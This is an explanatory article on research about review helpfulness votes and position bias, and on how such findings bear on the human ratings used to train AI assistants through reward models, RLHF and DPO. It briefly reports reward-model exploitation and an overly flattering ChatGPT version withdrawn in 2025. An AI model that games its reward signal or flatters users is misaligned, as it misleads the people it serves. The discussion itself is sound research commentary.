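# What online helpfulness votes show about crowd judgments of usefulness, and what carries over to ratings that train AI assistants

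## What is a helpfulness vote, and how do human ratings train an assistant?

A helpfulness vote is a reader's click marking an online review or forum answer as helpful or unhelpful. Shops and forums use these votes mainly to decide which reviews the next visitor sees first. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT collect related judgments by asking people which of two answers is better, or whether a single answer was any good. They then train the assistant on these judgments. Two decades of research have found that helpfulness votes are influenced by factors that have little to do with the quality of the text, such as its place on the page, its length and whether the reader already agreed with it. If people judge an assistant's answers under similar conditions, training may build the same distortions into the assistant.

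### The vote on a review

In the 2000s, Amazon asked readers of each review "Was this review helpful to you?" and showed a tally such as "26 of 32 people found the following review helpful". *How Opinions are Received by Online Communities* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil et al., 2009) analysed more than four million Amazon book reviews and treated each vote as an opinion about an opinion. The voter judges a stranger's view of a book rather than the book itself.

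The helpfulness ratio is the share of voters who found a review helpful, so 26 helpful votes out of 32 gives 0.81. The total number of votes, 32, roughly measures how many people read the review and cared enough to click. A review with 2 helpful votes out of 2 has a higher ratio than one with 300 out of 400, but it has a far smaller audience and hardly any evidence behind it. Most reviews get few votes. In the four product categories of 2014 Amazon data that *Predicting Helpfulness of Online Reviews* (2020) examined, about half the reviews had no votes and another 39% had between one and five.

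The ratio also assumes that a "not helpful" click is the reverse of a "helpful" one. Yu, Gutt and Khern-am-nuai (2024), in *Review Helpfulness Scores vs. Review Unhelpfulness Scores*, tested this on 157,285 reviews that users of a large Asian restaurant site posted in 2016. They counted the votes of each kind that arrived within 30 days, and used the site's reading logs to adjust for how many people had opened each review. Of the features that make a review gather helpful votes, only the star rating also predicted unhelpful ones. People who had recently received unhelpful votes went on to cast more of them, so some of those votes probably depend more on the voter than on the review.

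Several sites have since dropped the "not helpful" button. *Fewer Reviews but Better Content* (Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) names Amazon and TripAdvisor among them and notes that people often misused downvotes to target others. Without that button, there is no way to calculate what share of a review's votes were "helpful". There is only a count of helpful clicks, which tends to grow as more people read the review, whatever its quality. Many of the classic studies rely on that share, which Amazon's present interface could not produce.

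Sites also differ in how they use votes to order reviews. Amazon's current guide for shoppers lists two sorting options, "Top reviews", which are those other people found most helpful, and "Most recent". "Top reviews" has not been ranked by votes alone since at least 2015, when Amazon introduced a machine-learned model that weighs helpful votes along with factors such as a review's age and whether the reviewer bought the product, according to GeekWire's *Amazon changes its influential formula for calculating product ratings*. Votes can still outweigh age. Which?'s *How to use Amazon reviews* (2021) gave the example of a 2017 review that might appear above newer ones, and also reported that sites were selling helpful votes to merchants who wanted particular reviews near the top. Judge.me uses a much simpler rule, described in *How products and reviews are ranked on reviews site*, in which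 the "Most helpful" option sorts reviews by number of thumbs-up, then by date. In both systems, earlier votes influence which reviews later voters see.

### The rating of an assistant's answer

An assistant starts as a language model trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. This training gives the model a lot of information, but the model still answers questions badly. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook also known as the RLHF Book, gives an example in which one large model, with no further training, is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a list of dated news items. A different model that has had further training names Bush, gives his terms of office and stops. Developers call this further training post-training, and they use human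 ratings in it in three main ways.

The first is the preference comparison, in which a rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. Developers hire professional raters through data vendors for most of this work. According to Lambert, a small contract costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, with long written instructions on what counts as a good answer. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one answer. Anthropic's early interface had eight grades of preference, but its researchers trained only on which answer the rater preferred.

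*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) shows what rating is like for the rater. The researchers paid 300 people $3 each to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs of answers, with three people judging every pair. The text was blurry until the reader moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could log what each person read. Raters went back to something they had already read in 54% of trials, most often to the answer they ended up choosing, and they tended to skip the later parts of answers. When a prompt asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties, at least one rater chose an answer that drifted into the use of mayonnaise as a weapon over one that suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix.

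The second kind of rating comes from users of finished products, who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer or choose between two answers shown side by side. The third comes from public comparison sites. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can declare a tie. It exists mainly to rank models rather than to train them, and it has become a business, with revenue running at about $100 million a year according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course based on the book.

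A comparison shows only that the winner was better than the one alternative on the screen. Lambert points out that both answers may be right, or both wrong.

### From comparisons to a trained assistant

To train on thousands of such choices, developers need to turn them into scores. The usual tool is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score r, and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap between the two scores:

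P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the scores are equal, A wins half the time. A has a 73% chance of winning with a one-point lead and an 88% chance with a two-point lead. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change these chances.

A reward model is a second language model, usually a copy of the assistant at an earlier stage, that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. Developers fit it to the comparisons by adjusting its parameters so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices raters made. To do this, they minimise the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Surprising choices change the parameters much more than choices the model already predicted with near certainty. After fitting, the model can score answers that no person has read, which makes the next step practical.

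That step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The assistant writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, write the goal as:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(new assistant, starting assistant)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new assistant's answers have drifted from those of the version it started as. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and training for a high score without restraint would exploit the model's errors. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution to this problem is to multiply each answer's old probability by e^(r/β), then rescale the results so that they add up to one. If β is 0.5 and one answer scores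 one point higher than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, works backwards from that solution. Since the solution gives the best assistant's probabilities for a given set of scores, an assistant's probabilities also imply a set of scores. The implied score of an answer is β × log(new probability / old probability), plus a term that is the same for both answers and so cancels out. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula lets developers train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The comparisons stay the same, as does the assumption that a choice reflects the quality of the answers.

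Human comparisons are no longer the only source of training feedback, and may not be the main one. Lambert describes post-training in 2026 as a mixture of imitation of good answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. For open-ended tasks, some developers now use rubrics, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as lists of explicit criteria that a language model marks one by one. In other cases a language model replaces the human rater entirely. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that this avoids the difficulty of collecting human labels on a large scale. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a weighted set of reward signals for ChatGPT, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether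 users like them. Nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models. The case for using human preferences is strongest where no program can check the answer, as with tone or clarity. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but are hard to inspect.

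### Noise and bias

The rater who chose the mayonnaise answer may have misread it, been tired, or found it funny. Errors like these are noise. They fall in different directions for different people, so they cancel out with enough judgments. Bias is error that falls in the same direction for most people, and collecting more judgments doesn't remove it.

Suppose two answers are equally useful, but one is longer and 60% of raters would pick it. With 100 judgments, the longer answer will probably win between 50% and 70% of the time. With 10,000, it will win between 59% and 61% of the time. The extra data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't move it toward 50%, the correct figure for equally useful answers. A reward model fitted to these choices would score the longer answer about 0.4 points higher.

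Ferrara and colleagues prove the stronger result that the formula predicts exactly the same choices if we take 0.4 points from the contribution of the raters' bias and add them to the true worth of length. Comparisons can therefore show that one rater favours length more than another does, but not how much of a taste shared by all the raters is a mistake. Determining that requires information from outside the comparisons.

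The same influence can be noise or bias, depending on the set-up. If raters lean towards the answer on the left, that is a bias when the same system's answers always appear there. It is noise when a program shuffles the sides, as in the study by de Langis and colleagues. On a review page, noise is a bigger worry than bias for a review with three votes, but a smaller one for a review with three thousand.

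### Seeming useful and being useful

In the narrow sense, a review is helpful if it leads a shopper to a better purchase. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues distinguish this from helpfulness "in the wild", which is whatever Amazon's users reward when they vote. Amazon asks whether a review was helpful right next to its text, so readers are likely to answer straight after reading, before they have bought anything. A vote cast then records how useful the review seemed. Most votes cannot reflect its realised usefulness, or how much it improved the decision, because that only becomes clear later.

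Paid raters are even less likely to see whether an answer worked. They usually judge answers to somebody else's question, and the raters in the beef patty comparison did not have to cook anything. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down can judge better, because they asked the question themselves and may already have run the code or sent the email. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But many clicks still come within seconds of reading. When OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, it explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Automatic checks partly avoid this problem because they are based on running the program, not on how it looks, although users want more from a program than that it passes its tests.

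The difference between how useful a text seems and how useful it turns out to be can bias ratings, whereas random differences would matter little. The bias arises when some feature makes text seem more useful to nearly everyone without making it so. Length and a confident tone are the obvious candidates.

### The two settings side by side

The judgments also differ in their effects. A helpfulness vote moves a finished review up or down a page without changing its wording, while a rating used in training changes how the assistant writes later answers, including those to people who never rated anything.

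| | Voter on a review site | Paid rater | User of an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Any reader who chooses to click | A worker hired through a vendor or a crowdwork site | Any user who chooses to click |
| What they see | One review at a time, in an order the site has chosen | A prompt, usually someone else's, and two or more answers | An answer to their own question, sometimes two |
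| Do they see others' judgments? | Often: a tally beside the review, and an order that reflects past votes | Not normally | Not normally |
| Are they paid? | No | Yes, and they work to written instructions | No |
| What the judgment is for | Ordering reviews for later readers | Fitting a reward model, or training the assistant directly | Comparing versions of the assistant; sometimes one reward signal among several |

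## Do helpfulness votes track the quality of a review?

One way to check helpfulness votes is to have other people carefully grade the same reviews and compare the two rankings. *Low-Quality Product Review Detection in Opinion Summarization* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2007) did this for reviews of digital cameras. Liu and colleagues were building a program to remove poor reviews before summarising the rest. Other researchers had trained similar programs on Amazon's votes, but Liu and colleagues doubted the votes were good enough to learn from.

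Liu and colleagues collected 23,141 reviews of 946 cameras. Half of the reviews had a helpfulness ratio above 0.9, and 9,100 had a perfect 1. They offered one of the perfect ones as an example of a review with better votes than it deserved. It was about a Canon PowerShot S500 and had 40 helpful votes out of 40. The reviewer spent most of the space on an error code that appeared when the lens failed to extend, and on how a tug, and later a bump on the side, got it working again. The camera's features got a short second paragraph.

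They attribute the skew to a tendency to judge other people's opinions kindly. But most camera reviews might help their readers, so a high ratio isn't necessarily an error. To show that voters are too generous, someone has to establish how good the reviews are.

### Four grades and two annotators

Liu and colleagues defined four grades by how much a review would help a shopper decide. A "best" review is detailed, covers several aspects of the camera and has enough evidence that a shopper might need to read nothing else. A "good" review is fairly complete but has less evidence. A "fair" review is brief and covers only some aspects. A "bad" review is misleading or mostly about something other than the camera, and a shopper can ignore it. Their example of a bad review warned another reviewer, who had recommended generic batteries, that such batteries had exploded while charging.

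Two hired annotators applied this standard separately to about 50 reviews for each of 100 cameras, 4,909 in all. They gave the same grade to 87% of the reviews. If each had dealt out the same mix of grades at random, they would have agreed on 32%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, sets chance at 0 and perfect agreement at 1:

kappa = (0.874 − 0.321) / (1 − 0.321) = 0.81

The annotators' grades differed by more than one step on only five reviews. The first annotator graded 40% of the reviews "bad" and 7% "best", which is hard to reconcile with the approval rates on the site, where half the reviews had more than 90% approval.

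To compare the grades with the votes, Liu and colleagues took pairs of reviews of the same camera that had different grades, and checked which of the two had the higher helpfulness ratio:

error rate = pairs that the votes put in the wrong order / all pairs with different grades

The score would be 0 if the votes matched the grades perfectly, 1 if they reversed them, and about 0.5 if a coin toss decided each pair. The votes scored 0.448 against the first annotator's grades and 0.446 against the second's, only slightly better than chance.

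This figure is uncertain because Liu and colleagues don't explain how they counted ties. About 39% of all the reviews had a perfect ratio, so in about 15% of pairs both reviews would have had one, and the votes could not order them. If they counted ties as errors, the votes were right for about 65% of the remaining pairs. If they counted ties as correct, the votes were right for about 47%, slightly worse than guessing. They also mention no minimum number of votes, so some of the disagreement is probably noise from small counts.

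Finally, a third person, who had seen neither the standard nor the existing orders, compared the two reviews in each of 100 pairs on which the votes and the first annotator disagreed. This person agreed with the annotator on 85 pairs and with the votes on 15. A fourth person did the same comparisons and also split 85 to 15, though not on exactly the same pairs. Since the votes and the annotator disagreed on about 45% of all pairs, a new judge would have rejected the votes' order in at least 38% of all pairs and the annotator's in at least 7%.

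### Did the annotators reward the wrong thing?

One objection to the annotators' standard is that it favours completeness, which shoppers may not want. Results from a program that Liu and colleagues later built to separate bad reviews from the rest give this some support. Using only the number of sentences, their average length and how many mentioned a camera feature, the program matched the first annotator on 74% of reviews it had not seen before. Adding counts of words, products, brands and features raised this to 83%. Labelling every review acceptable would have scored about 60%, so the annotators' judgments of quality depended a good deal on how much a review contained.

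A shopper who has already read the product page and three thorough reviews learns little from a fourth, but one paragraph about a lens that jams might put them off the camera altogether. By that standard, the 40 people who voted for the PowerShot review had good reason to. The reviewer described a fault that they said many other owners had reported online, and explained how they had got round it. The battery warning is harder to judge because it offers little evidence, but a reader about to follow the other reviewer's advice might have been glad of it.

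The objection weakens the grades more than the test on disputed pairs, because nobody had told the two fresh judges to prefer thorough reviews, though they may have done so anyway. Liu and colleagues also made a small comparison with outside ratings. For nine cameras, they compared the balance of positive and negative comments on image quality with the ratings given by professional editors at the website CNET. The match improved when they first discarded the reviews that their program classed as bad. This suggests that such reviews were a poor guide to image quality, although the researchers didn't try discarding reviews with low votes instead.

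A study with a much looser standard answers the objection better. Tsur and Rappoport (2009), in *REVRANK*, thought strict rules suited cameras, which have a short list of features, better than books. They also worried that anyone who grades thousands of reviews becomes an expert on the product and stops reading like a customer. They gave their own evaluators only a general definition: a helpful review gives enough information about the plot, style or anything else to support a rational decision to buy or read the book.

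The study used four batches of six reviews for each of five bestsellers, including *The Da Vinci Code*. In each batch, two reviews came from the top of a ranking that imitated Amazon's use of votes, two came from the top of a ranking by the study's own program, and two were picked at random from outside the top of the vote ranking. Three people then ranked each batch by helpfulness, and nobody saw more than one batch for the same book. All three placed a review within two places of each other 73% of the time, compared with 39% expected from random orders.

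The reviews with the best votes did only slightly better than the random ones. Small vote counts can't explain this, because the reviews at the top of the vote ranking averaged 71 votes each. A preference for completeness can't explain it either, because the evaluators preferred the program's picks, which averaged about 200 words, to the vote-ranked reviews, which averaged about 350. One of the program's picks came first in 85% of batches. The program looks for terms that are common in reviews of the book but rare in ordinary English, such as "the Council of Nicea" for *The Da Vinci Code*, and scores reviews by how many of these terms they contain relative to their length.

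The experiment was small, with 40 vote-ranked reviews and 40 random ones, and the researchers had a program to promote. Still, one of their examples shows how votes and considered judgments can differ. A reviewer of Thomas Friedman's *The World is Flat* had written a parody of the book's repetitive jargon. On Amazon, 13 of 15 votes rated the review helpful, but two of the three evaluators ranked it last in its batch. The voters presumably enjoyed the joke, and some may have learned what they needed to know about Friedman's prose.

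Helpfulness votes are a weak guide to which review a careful reader would pick, whether the standard is strict or loose. But voters may still be right about what helps them. The people who graded the reviews weren't choosing a camera or a book at the time, and Tsur and Rappoport concede that neither method fully solves this problem. Someone who intends to buy may value a poor review because it adds one fact to what they already know. The paid raters who compare an assistant's answers are in much the same position as these annotators, so when raters and users disagree, it isn't obvious whose judgment better reflects how useful an answer turned out to be.

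### Who votes at all

Only a small share of readers vote. Suppose 100 people read a dull review, two click "helpful", and the other 98 don't vote. The review has a perfect ratio because the ratio counts only votes. This could account for much of the skew towards favourable votes, even if nobody is being generous.

*What Makes a Review Voted?* (Kuan, Hui and colleagues, 2015) examined separately what predicts whether a review gets any votes and what predicts a high helpfulness ratio among reviews that do. The study used 37,007 Amazon reviews of DVDs and 89,362 of books, all at least three months old. About 76% of the DVD reviews and 82% of the book reviews had at least one vote.

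Reviews whose star rating was far from the product's average were more likely to get votes than reviews close to it, but those votes were less favourable. For DVDs, each star of distance from the average lowered the helpfulness ratio by about 0.10. A one-star review of a film that averages 4.5 stars would therefore have a ratio about 0.35 lower than a review that matched the average. An unusual rating stands out on the page, so people stop to read the review, and many of them then vote it unhelpful.

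Other features affected the chance of getting a vote and the ratio in the same direction. DVD reviews with many negative words and few positive ones got a vote 82% of the time and averaged ten votes each. Reviews with many positive words and few negative ones got a vote 71% of the time and averaged 4.5. Negative language was also associated with a slightly higher ratio. A "top reviewer" badge raised both the chance of a vote and the ratio.

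Most studies drop reviews without votes, which can make their estimates of such effects too large or too small. Extreme reviews attract votes more easily, so a middling review that gets votes probably has some other merit that the researchers haven't measured, such as good writing. Comparing the two makes extremity look more harmful than it is. Kuan and colleagues corrected for this with a method developed by the economist James Heckman, which first estimates each review's chance of getting a vote, then uses that estimate to adjust the analysis of the ratio. Without the correction, the estimated penalty for an extreme rating was about 30% too large, and the estimates of several other effects were too small.

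The correction is less reliable than the raw pattern. Both steps use the same list of review characteristics, so the correction depends heavily on statistical assumptions about everything the researchers left out. In one version of the analysis for books, the estimated link between the two steps nearly disappears. The finding that some kinds of review attract voters and others don't does not depend on the correction.

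Voters also react to how the site has ranked a review. In the Amazon data analysed in *Was this review helpful to you?* (2014), reviews drew more votes when they were ranked higher or lower than they deserved. The votes were more favourable for reviews ranked too low and less favourable for those ranked too high. Some people seem to vote to correct the order. If so, a helpful vote can mean that a review should be ranked higher, and the same share of helpful votes may mean different things at the top and bottom of a page.

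A preference comparison avoids selective voting, because the rater has to judge every pair they receive. The rater also can't favor both answers out of general kindness, because they must choose one unless ties are allowed. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an assistant's answer allow selective voting again, because users can ignore them.

### The votes against

Unhelpful votes are probably not good evidence of low quality either. In Yu and colleagues' data from a restaurant review site, the star rating was the only feature of a review that predicted both helpful and unhelpful votes. The average review on that site received six helpful votes in its first 30 days and only 0.02 unhelpful ones.

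Reviews of about four stars, close to the site's average rating, got the fewest unhelpful votes. Other things being equal, a one-star review got about 2.4 times as many.

Yu and colleagues tested whether receiving unhelpful votes leads people to cast them. They matched each user who received unhelpful votes in a given month with a similar user who received none, taking into account how many votes of each kind both had cast before. The users who had received unhelpful votes cast an average of 0.40 more unhelpful votes that month than their matches, and the difference held in every month of 2016. This looks like retaliation against other users in general, since the site doesn't reveal who cast a vote. But matching can't rule out every other explanation. For example, a spell of bad temper could lead someone both to write irritating reviews and to vote others down.

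About a tenth of the site's voters cast only unhelpful votes that year, and these voters were among the least involved in the site. They had written fewer than five reviews each on average, compared with 55 for people who cast both helpful and unhelpful votes.

These findings may not hold for Amazon, where "unhelpful" votes were common in Kuan and colleagues' data. The average helpfulness ratio was 0.72 for DVD reviews and 0.67 for book reviews, and a review's features predicted the ratio to some extent. On a site where almost nobody clicks "unhelpful", the few who do are likely to be unusual.

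### Do votes predict what people buy?

The case for helpfulness votes is that shoppers seem to act on them. In *An Analysis of the Differential Impact of Reviews and Reviewers at Amazon.com*, Dhanasobhon, Chen and Smith (2007) recorded the prices, reviews, votes and sales ranks of 535 newly released books daily for up to 195 days. Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so to work out how ranks relate to sales, they ordered seven copies of two obscure books and watched the ranks jump, in one case from 662,973 to 5,521.

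They then looked at how each book's rank had changed since its release. A higher average star rating went with higher sales, as earlier research had found. Among books with the same overall average, a one-star higher average in reviews with more than 80% helpful votes went with about 60% higher sales, by the researchers' own conversion from rank. This link was stronger for less popular books, about which shoppers have less information. Ratings from Amazon's top 1,000 reviewers had no such additional link to sales, so a reviewer's status seems to have mattered less than the votes on the particular review.

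This is decent evidence that highly voted reviews have influence, but it's hard to tell how much of that influence comes from the reviews themselves. At the time, Amazon used votes to choose two "spotlight" reviews and displayed them ahead of the others. When Dhanasobhon and colleagues added the star ratings of these two reviews to the analysis, those ratings had the strongest link with sales, and the estimate for highly voted reviews in general fell from 0.50 to 0.30. Shoppers may have read the spotlight reviews because they came first. They could also see the vote tally beside each review and may have trusted it. And since this wasn't an experiment, a book that was becoming popular could have gained buyers and voters who liked it at the same time.

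Even clear evidence of a causal effect on sales would not show whether a review turned out to be useful to shoppers. Sales figures include a shopper who buys a book because of a glowing review and then abandons it, but not one who reads a frank review and sensibly buys nothing.

*Estimating the Helpfulness and Economic Impact of Product Reviews* (Ghose and Ipeirotis, 2011) found that a feature of reviews can go with more favourable votes but lower sales, or the reverse. Ghose and Ipeirotis tracked 411 cameras, DVDs and audio and video players on Amazon for 15 months, and used a program to estimate how far each sentence in a review was personal opinion rather than product description. Among audio and video players, reviews that mixed opinion and description got more favourable votes but went with lower sales. Reviews with more opinion overall got less favourable votes but went with higher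 sales for players and cameras. These opposite patterns would be odd if votes and sales both measured usefulness. Ghose and Ipeirotis left votes out of their sales analysis because other, unmeasured qualities of a review might affect both, so their results don't show whether votes predict sales.

They also found that a detailed negative review could be associated with increased sales. They reasoned that a shopper may read about a drawback, decide it doesn't matter to them, and buy with more confidence. That would be realised usefulness, but a review that talked someone into a mistake could affect sales rank in the same way.

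Ghose and Ipeirotis did find that votes can serve as a rough filter. Two coders read 1,000 reviews without seeing the votes and marked each as informative or not, with a kappa of 0.74. A cutoff of 0.6 in the helpfulness ratio best reproduced their judgments. A review that 55% of voters found helpful therefore fell on the uninformative side, as one would expect if votes lean towards approval. Sorting reviews into two groups is much easier than ranking them, however, and these coders, like Liu's annotators, weren't shopping for the products.

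Votes, annotators' grades and sales don't measure whether a review turned out to help its readers. Researchers would have to follow buyers to measure that, for example by checking whether those who relied on highly voted reviews returned fewer products or were more satisfied a month later.

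## How far do position and early arrival decide which reviews are voted helpful?

Shoppers tend to start at the top of the page and read only some of the reviews, so the number of votes a review collects depends on where the site displays it as well as on its content. If the site ranks reviews by votes, a review that gains an early lead in votes can keep it.

### How an early lead grows

Jin, Animesh and Pinsonneault (2015), in *First-Mover Advantage in Online Review Platform*, describe how early reviews gain an advantage in votes. If each shopper reads three reviews, everyone reads a new book's first review while there are only three. Once there are sixty, only one shopper in twenty reads an average review. But the early review already has some votes, which put it near the top of the "most helpful" order, where many later shoppers begin. More people read it there, and some of them vote for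 it, which helps keep it near the top. A new review is briefly at the top of the "most recent" order and then sinks in both orders.

*The Matthew Effect in social commerce* (Wan, 2015) applies a term from sociology to helpfulness votes. The Matthew effect is the tendency of an advantage to attract further advantages, and it can benefit reviewers as well as reviews. *Analyzing Review Efficacy on Amazon.com* cites Wan for the point that readers use a reviewer's reputation as a shortcut to judging the review. Since reviewers earn a reputation largely through helpful votes, votes on their old reviews can lead to votes on their new ones.

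A better review can get fewer helpful votes because fewer people read it. Suppose 100 shoppers each read one review of a kettle and vote on whether it helped. Seventy read the top review, which helps 80% of them, and thirty read the second review, which helps 90%. The top review gets 56 helpful votes and the second gets 27.

| | Readers | Helpful votes | Helpfulness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top review | 70 | 56 | 0.80 |
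| Second review | 30 | 27 | 0.90 |

A site that ranks by the number of helpful votes will keep the worse review on top. The next 100 shoppers will widen its lead from 29 votes to 58. Even a second review that helped everyone would gain only 30 votes per 100 shoppers. To catch up, its advantage in quality has to be larger than the top review's advantage in readers:

(share helped by second) / (share helped by top) > (readers of top) / (readers of second)

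Here the left side is 90/80, or 1.125, and the right side is 70/30, or 2.33. If the top review drew only 52 of every 100 readers, the right side would be 1.08 and the better review would eventually win. But it would close the gap by only 1.6 votes per 100 shoppers, so a ten-vote lead would take about 625 shoppers to erase.

Ranking by helpfulness ratio would put the better kettle review first immediately, although ratios are unreliable when there are few votes. Exposure alone doesn't change the ratio, since the top review helps 80% of its readers whether it has 70 or 7,000 of them. So if early reviews have higher ratios as well as more votes, something besides exposure must explain the higher ratios.

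### What the sites' own data show

Liu and colleagues, whose annotators often disagreed with Amazon's votes, also looked at how those votes were spread among the reviews of 127 cameras, each with at least 50 reviews. The top-ranked review had more than 250 helpful votes on average and the second had more than 140, and the numbers fell steeply after that. Liu and colleagues called this "winner circle" bias and thought that a review with many votes gains authority as well as readers.

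The curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Amazon ranked reviews by their votes, so the top review was bound to have more votes than the second. Only the steepness of the drop is informative, and a steep drop could also mean the top review was much better than the rest.

Their second curve groups reviews by the month they appeared, counting from the camera's release. Earlier reviews clearly had more votes. Liu and colleagues attribute this "early bird" bias to older reviews having had longer to collect votes. That would make raw counts misleading, but a site could correct them by dividing each review's votes by its age. But if early votes also move a review to a better position, an early review should keep gaining votes faster than a new one.

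Jin and colleagues tried to separate a review's order of arrival from its age, using 4,811 Amazon reviews of 80 recent books. Early reviews had higher helpfulness ratios than later ones, even after the researchers controlled for how long each review had been up, its length, its star rating and several facts about the reviewer. These results were preliminary. The data include reviews with no votes, yet every review has a ratio and the average is only 0.36, so reviews without votes seem to count as zero. The statistical method handles zeros separately, but a zero could still mean either that nobody voted or that everyone who voted found the review unhelpful.

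*Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (Askalidis and Malthouse, 2016) found the same pattern in a much larger dataset, 238,809 reviews from four online retailers, with each product's reviews numbered in order of arrival. For unprompted reviews, its estimates imply that a product's first review gets about 1.8 votes and its twentieth about 1.0, while the helpfulness ratio falls from about 84% to 79%.

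Askalidis and Malthouse attribute the falling ratio to the retailers' default order, which put reviews with the highest ratios first. But as the kettle example shows, extra readers bring unhelpful votes as well as helpful ones, so being near the top raises a review's ratio only if people judge it more kindly there, perhaps because they can see that others liked it. If they don't, later reviews must really be less helpful.

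The data allow a partial test of whether later reviews are worse. Some customers wrote reviews only because the retailer had emailed them after a purchase. Their star ratings didn't change with order of arrival, and the later reviews were only slightly shorter. The helpfulness ratio still fell, at about half the rate for unprompted reviews. This suggests that worse writing isn't the whole explanation, although stars and length are crude measures of quality. Repetition could also explain the fall. The twentieth person to mention a noisy motor may write as well as the first, but a shopper who has read the other nineteen learns nothing new, and the lower ratio would then accurately reflect how useful the review is.

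Alzate, Arce-Urriza and Cebollada (2024), in *Is review visibility fostering helpful votes?*, measured position more directly. They recorded where each of 59,526 reviews from an American cosmetics shop appeared when sorted by "most helpful" and by "most recent". Reviews placed higher had considerably more helpful votes, after allowing for the characteristics of the review and the reviewer, and the link was stronger for the "most helpful" order. But that order already reflects earlier votes, so a review's quality could explain both its high place and its new votes. The "most recent" order depends only on dates, so its link with votes is better evidence that position has an effect. *The effect of review visibility and diagnosticity on review helpfulness* (2024) measured how long a review stays on the first page and found that this also helped predict helpfulness.

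### Shuffling the order

Experiments can separate position from quality by showing the same items to different people in different orders. Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, did this with science news. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, and paid them 12 cents each to look through a page of 100 stories and recommend the ones that reported important topics. Participants couldn't see how many recommendations a story had or what determined the order. The researchers analysed the choices of 1,518 people, leaving out anyone who had recommended more than 20 stories, since many of them had probably not read the stories properly.

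In one group, 199 people each saw the stories in a different random order. Every story appeared throughout the list, so the share of this group that recommended it measures its appeal apart from its position. Other groups saw one fixed order, that order reversed, a ranking by recommendations so far, or a list with the most recently recommended story at the top.

A story at the top of the page got about five times as much attention as one lower down. When the researchers ranked stories by recommendations, the order hardly changed after the first 50 or so people. They ran this version twice, with different people but the same starting order. Among the most appealing quarter of the stories, a story's votes in one run did not reliably predict its votes in the other, so which of them became popular was largely luck. Less appealing stories got few votes in both runs.

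So the ranking was poor at picking the best stories, but it filtered out many weak ones. Once it had settled, most people found at least eight of the 20 most appealing stories among the first 20 on their page, compared with about four in a random order. Moving the latest recommended story to the top measured appeal more accurately and repeatably, but put fewer appealing stories where people would see them. A site that wants to learn which reviews are good therefore has to show people some reviews that may not be good.

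In a companion paper, Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, put position and content into one formula:

chance of a vote = chance that the person looks at that position × chance that they vote for the story once they have looked

The kettle example uses the same formula, with 0.7 × 0.8 for the top review and 0.3 × 0.9 for the second. Hogg and Lerman estimated attention and appeal from the votes on randomly ordered lists. The most visible quarter of positions got about four times as much attention as the least visible quarter, while the most appealing quarter of stories had about three times the appeal of the least appealing quarter. Position therefore mattered at least as much as content on this page. The correlation between votes and appeal, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.45 when everyone saw the stories in the same fixed order and 0.77 when the most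 recently recommended story came first.

A list of 100 stories probably exaggerates the effect of position, since few people paid 12 cents will read to the end. The task also differs from deciding whether a review helped. But position affects people who aren't paid, too. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues, 2018) covers ten million article recommendations to users of a digital library and a reference manager, with some of the lists shuffled at random. Clicks depended strongly on an article's place in the list, although a click shows only that someone was curious.

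For real votes, the best evidence comes from a change at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Until August 2009, it listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and after that it listed them in random order. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) compared about 200,000 votes from before the change with 2.8 million from after it, all on the programming forum Stack Overflow. In pairs of answers with the same score, the older answer was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when it was always listed first than when the order was random.

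The effect was larger on pages with more answers. On pages with 15 answers, the older of two tied answers won about 35% of the pair's votes when their order was random and about 45% when it was always listed first. A random order puts it first half the time, so it must have won about 25% when listed second, which means that moving to first nearly doubled its share. A previous study of the same change found no significant effect, apparently because it combined pages with few answers and pages with many.

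On long pages, being older did not in itself help an answer. When the order was randomised, voters preferred the newer answer by about 65% to 35%. The newer answer was probably better, since it had reached the same score in less time. Listing the older answer first narrowed the gap but did not reverse it. On pages with only two or three answers, voters favoured the older one even when the order was random, so some early answers may simply have been good.

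### When the worse answer stays on top

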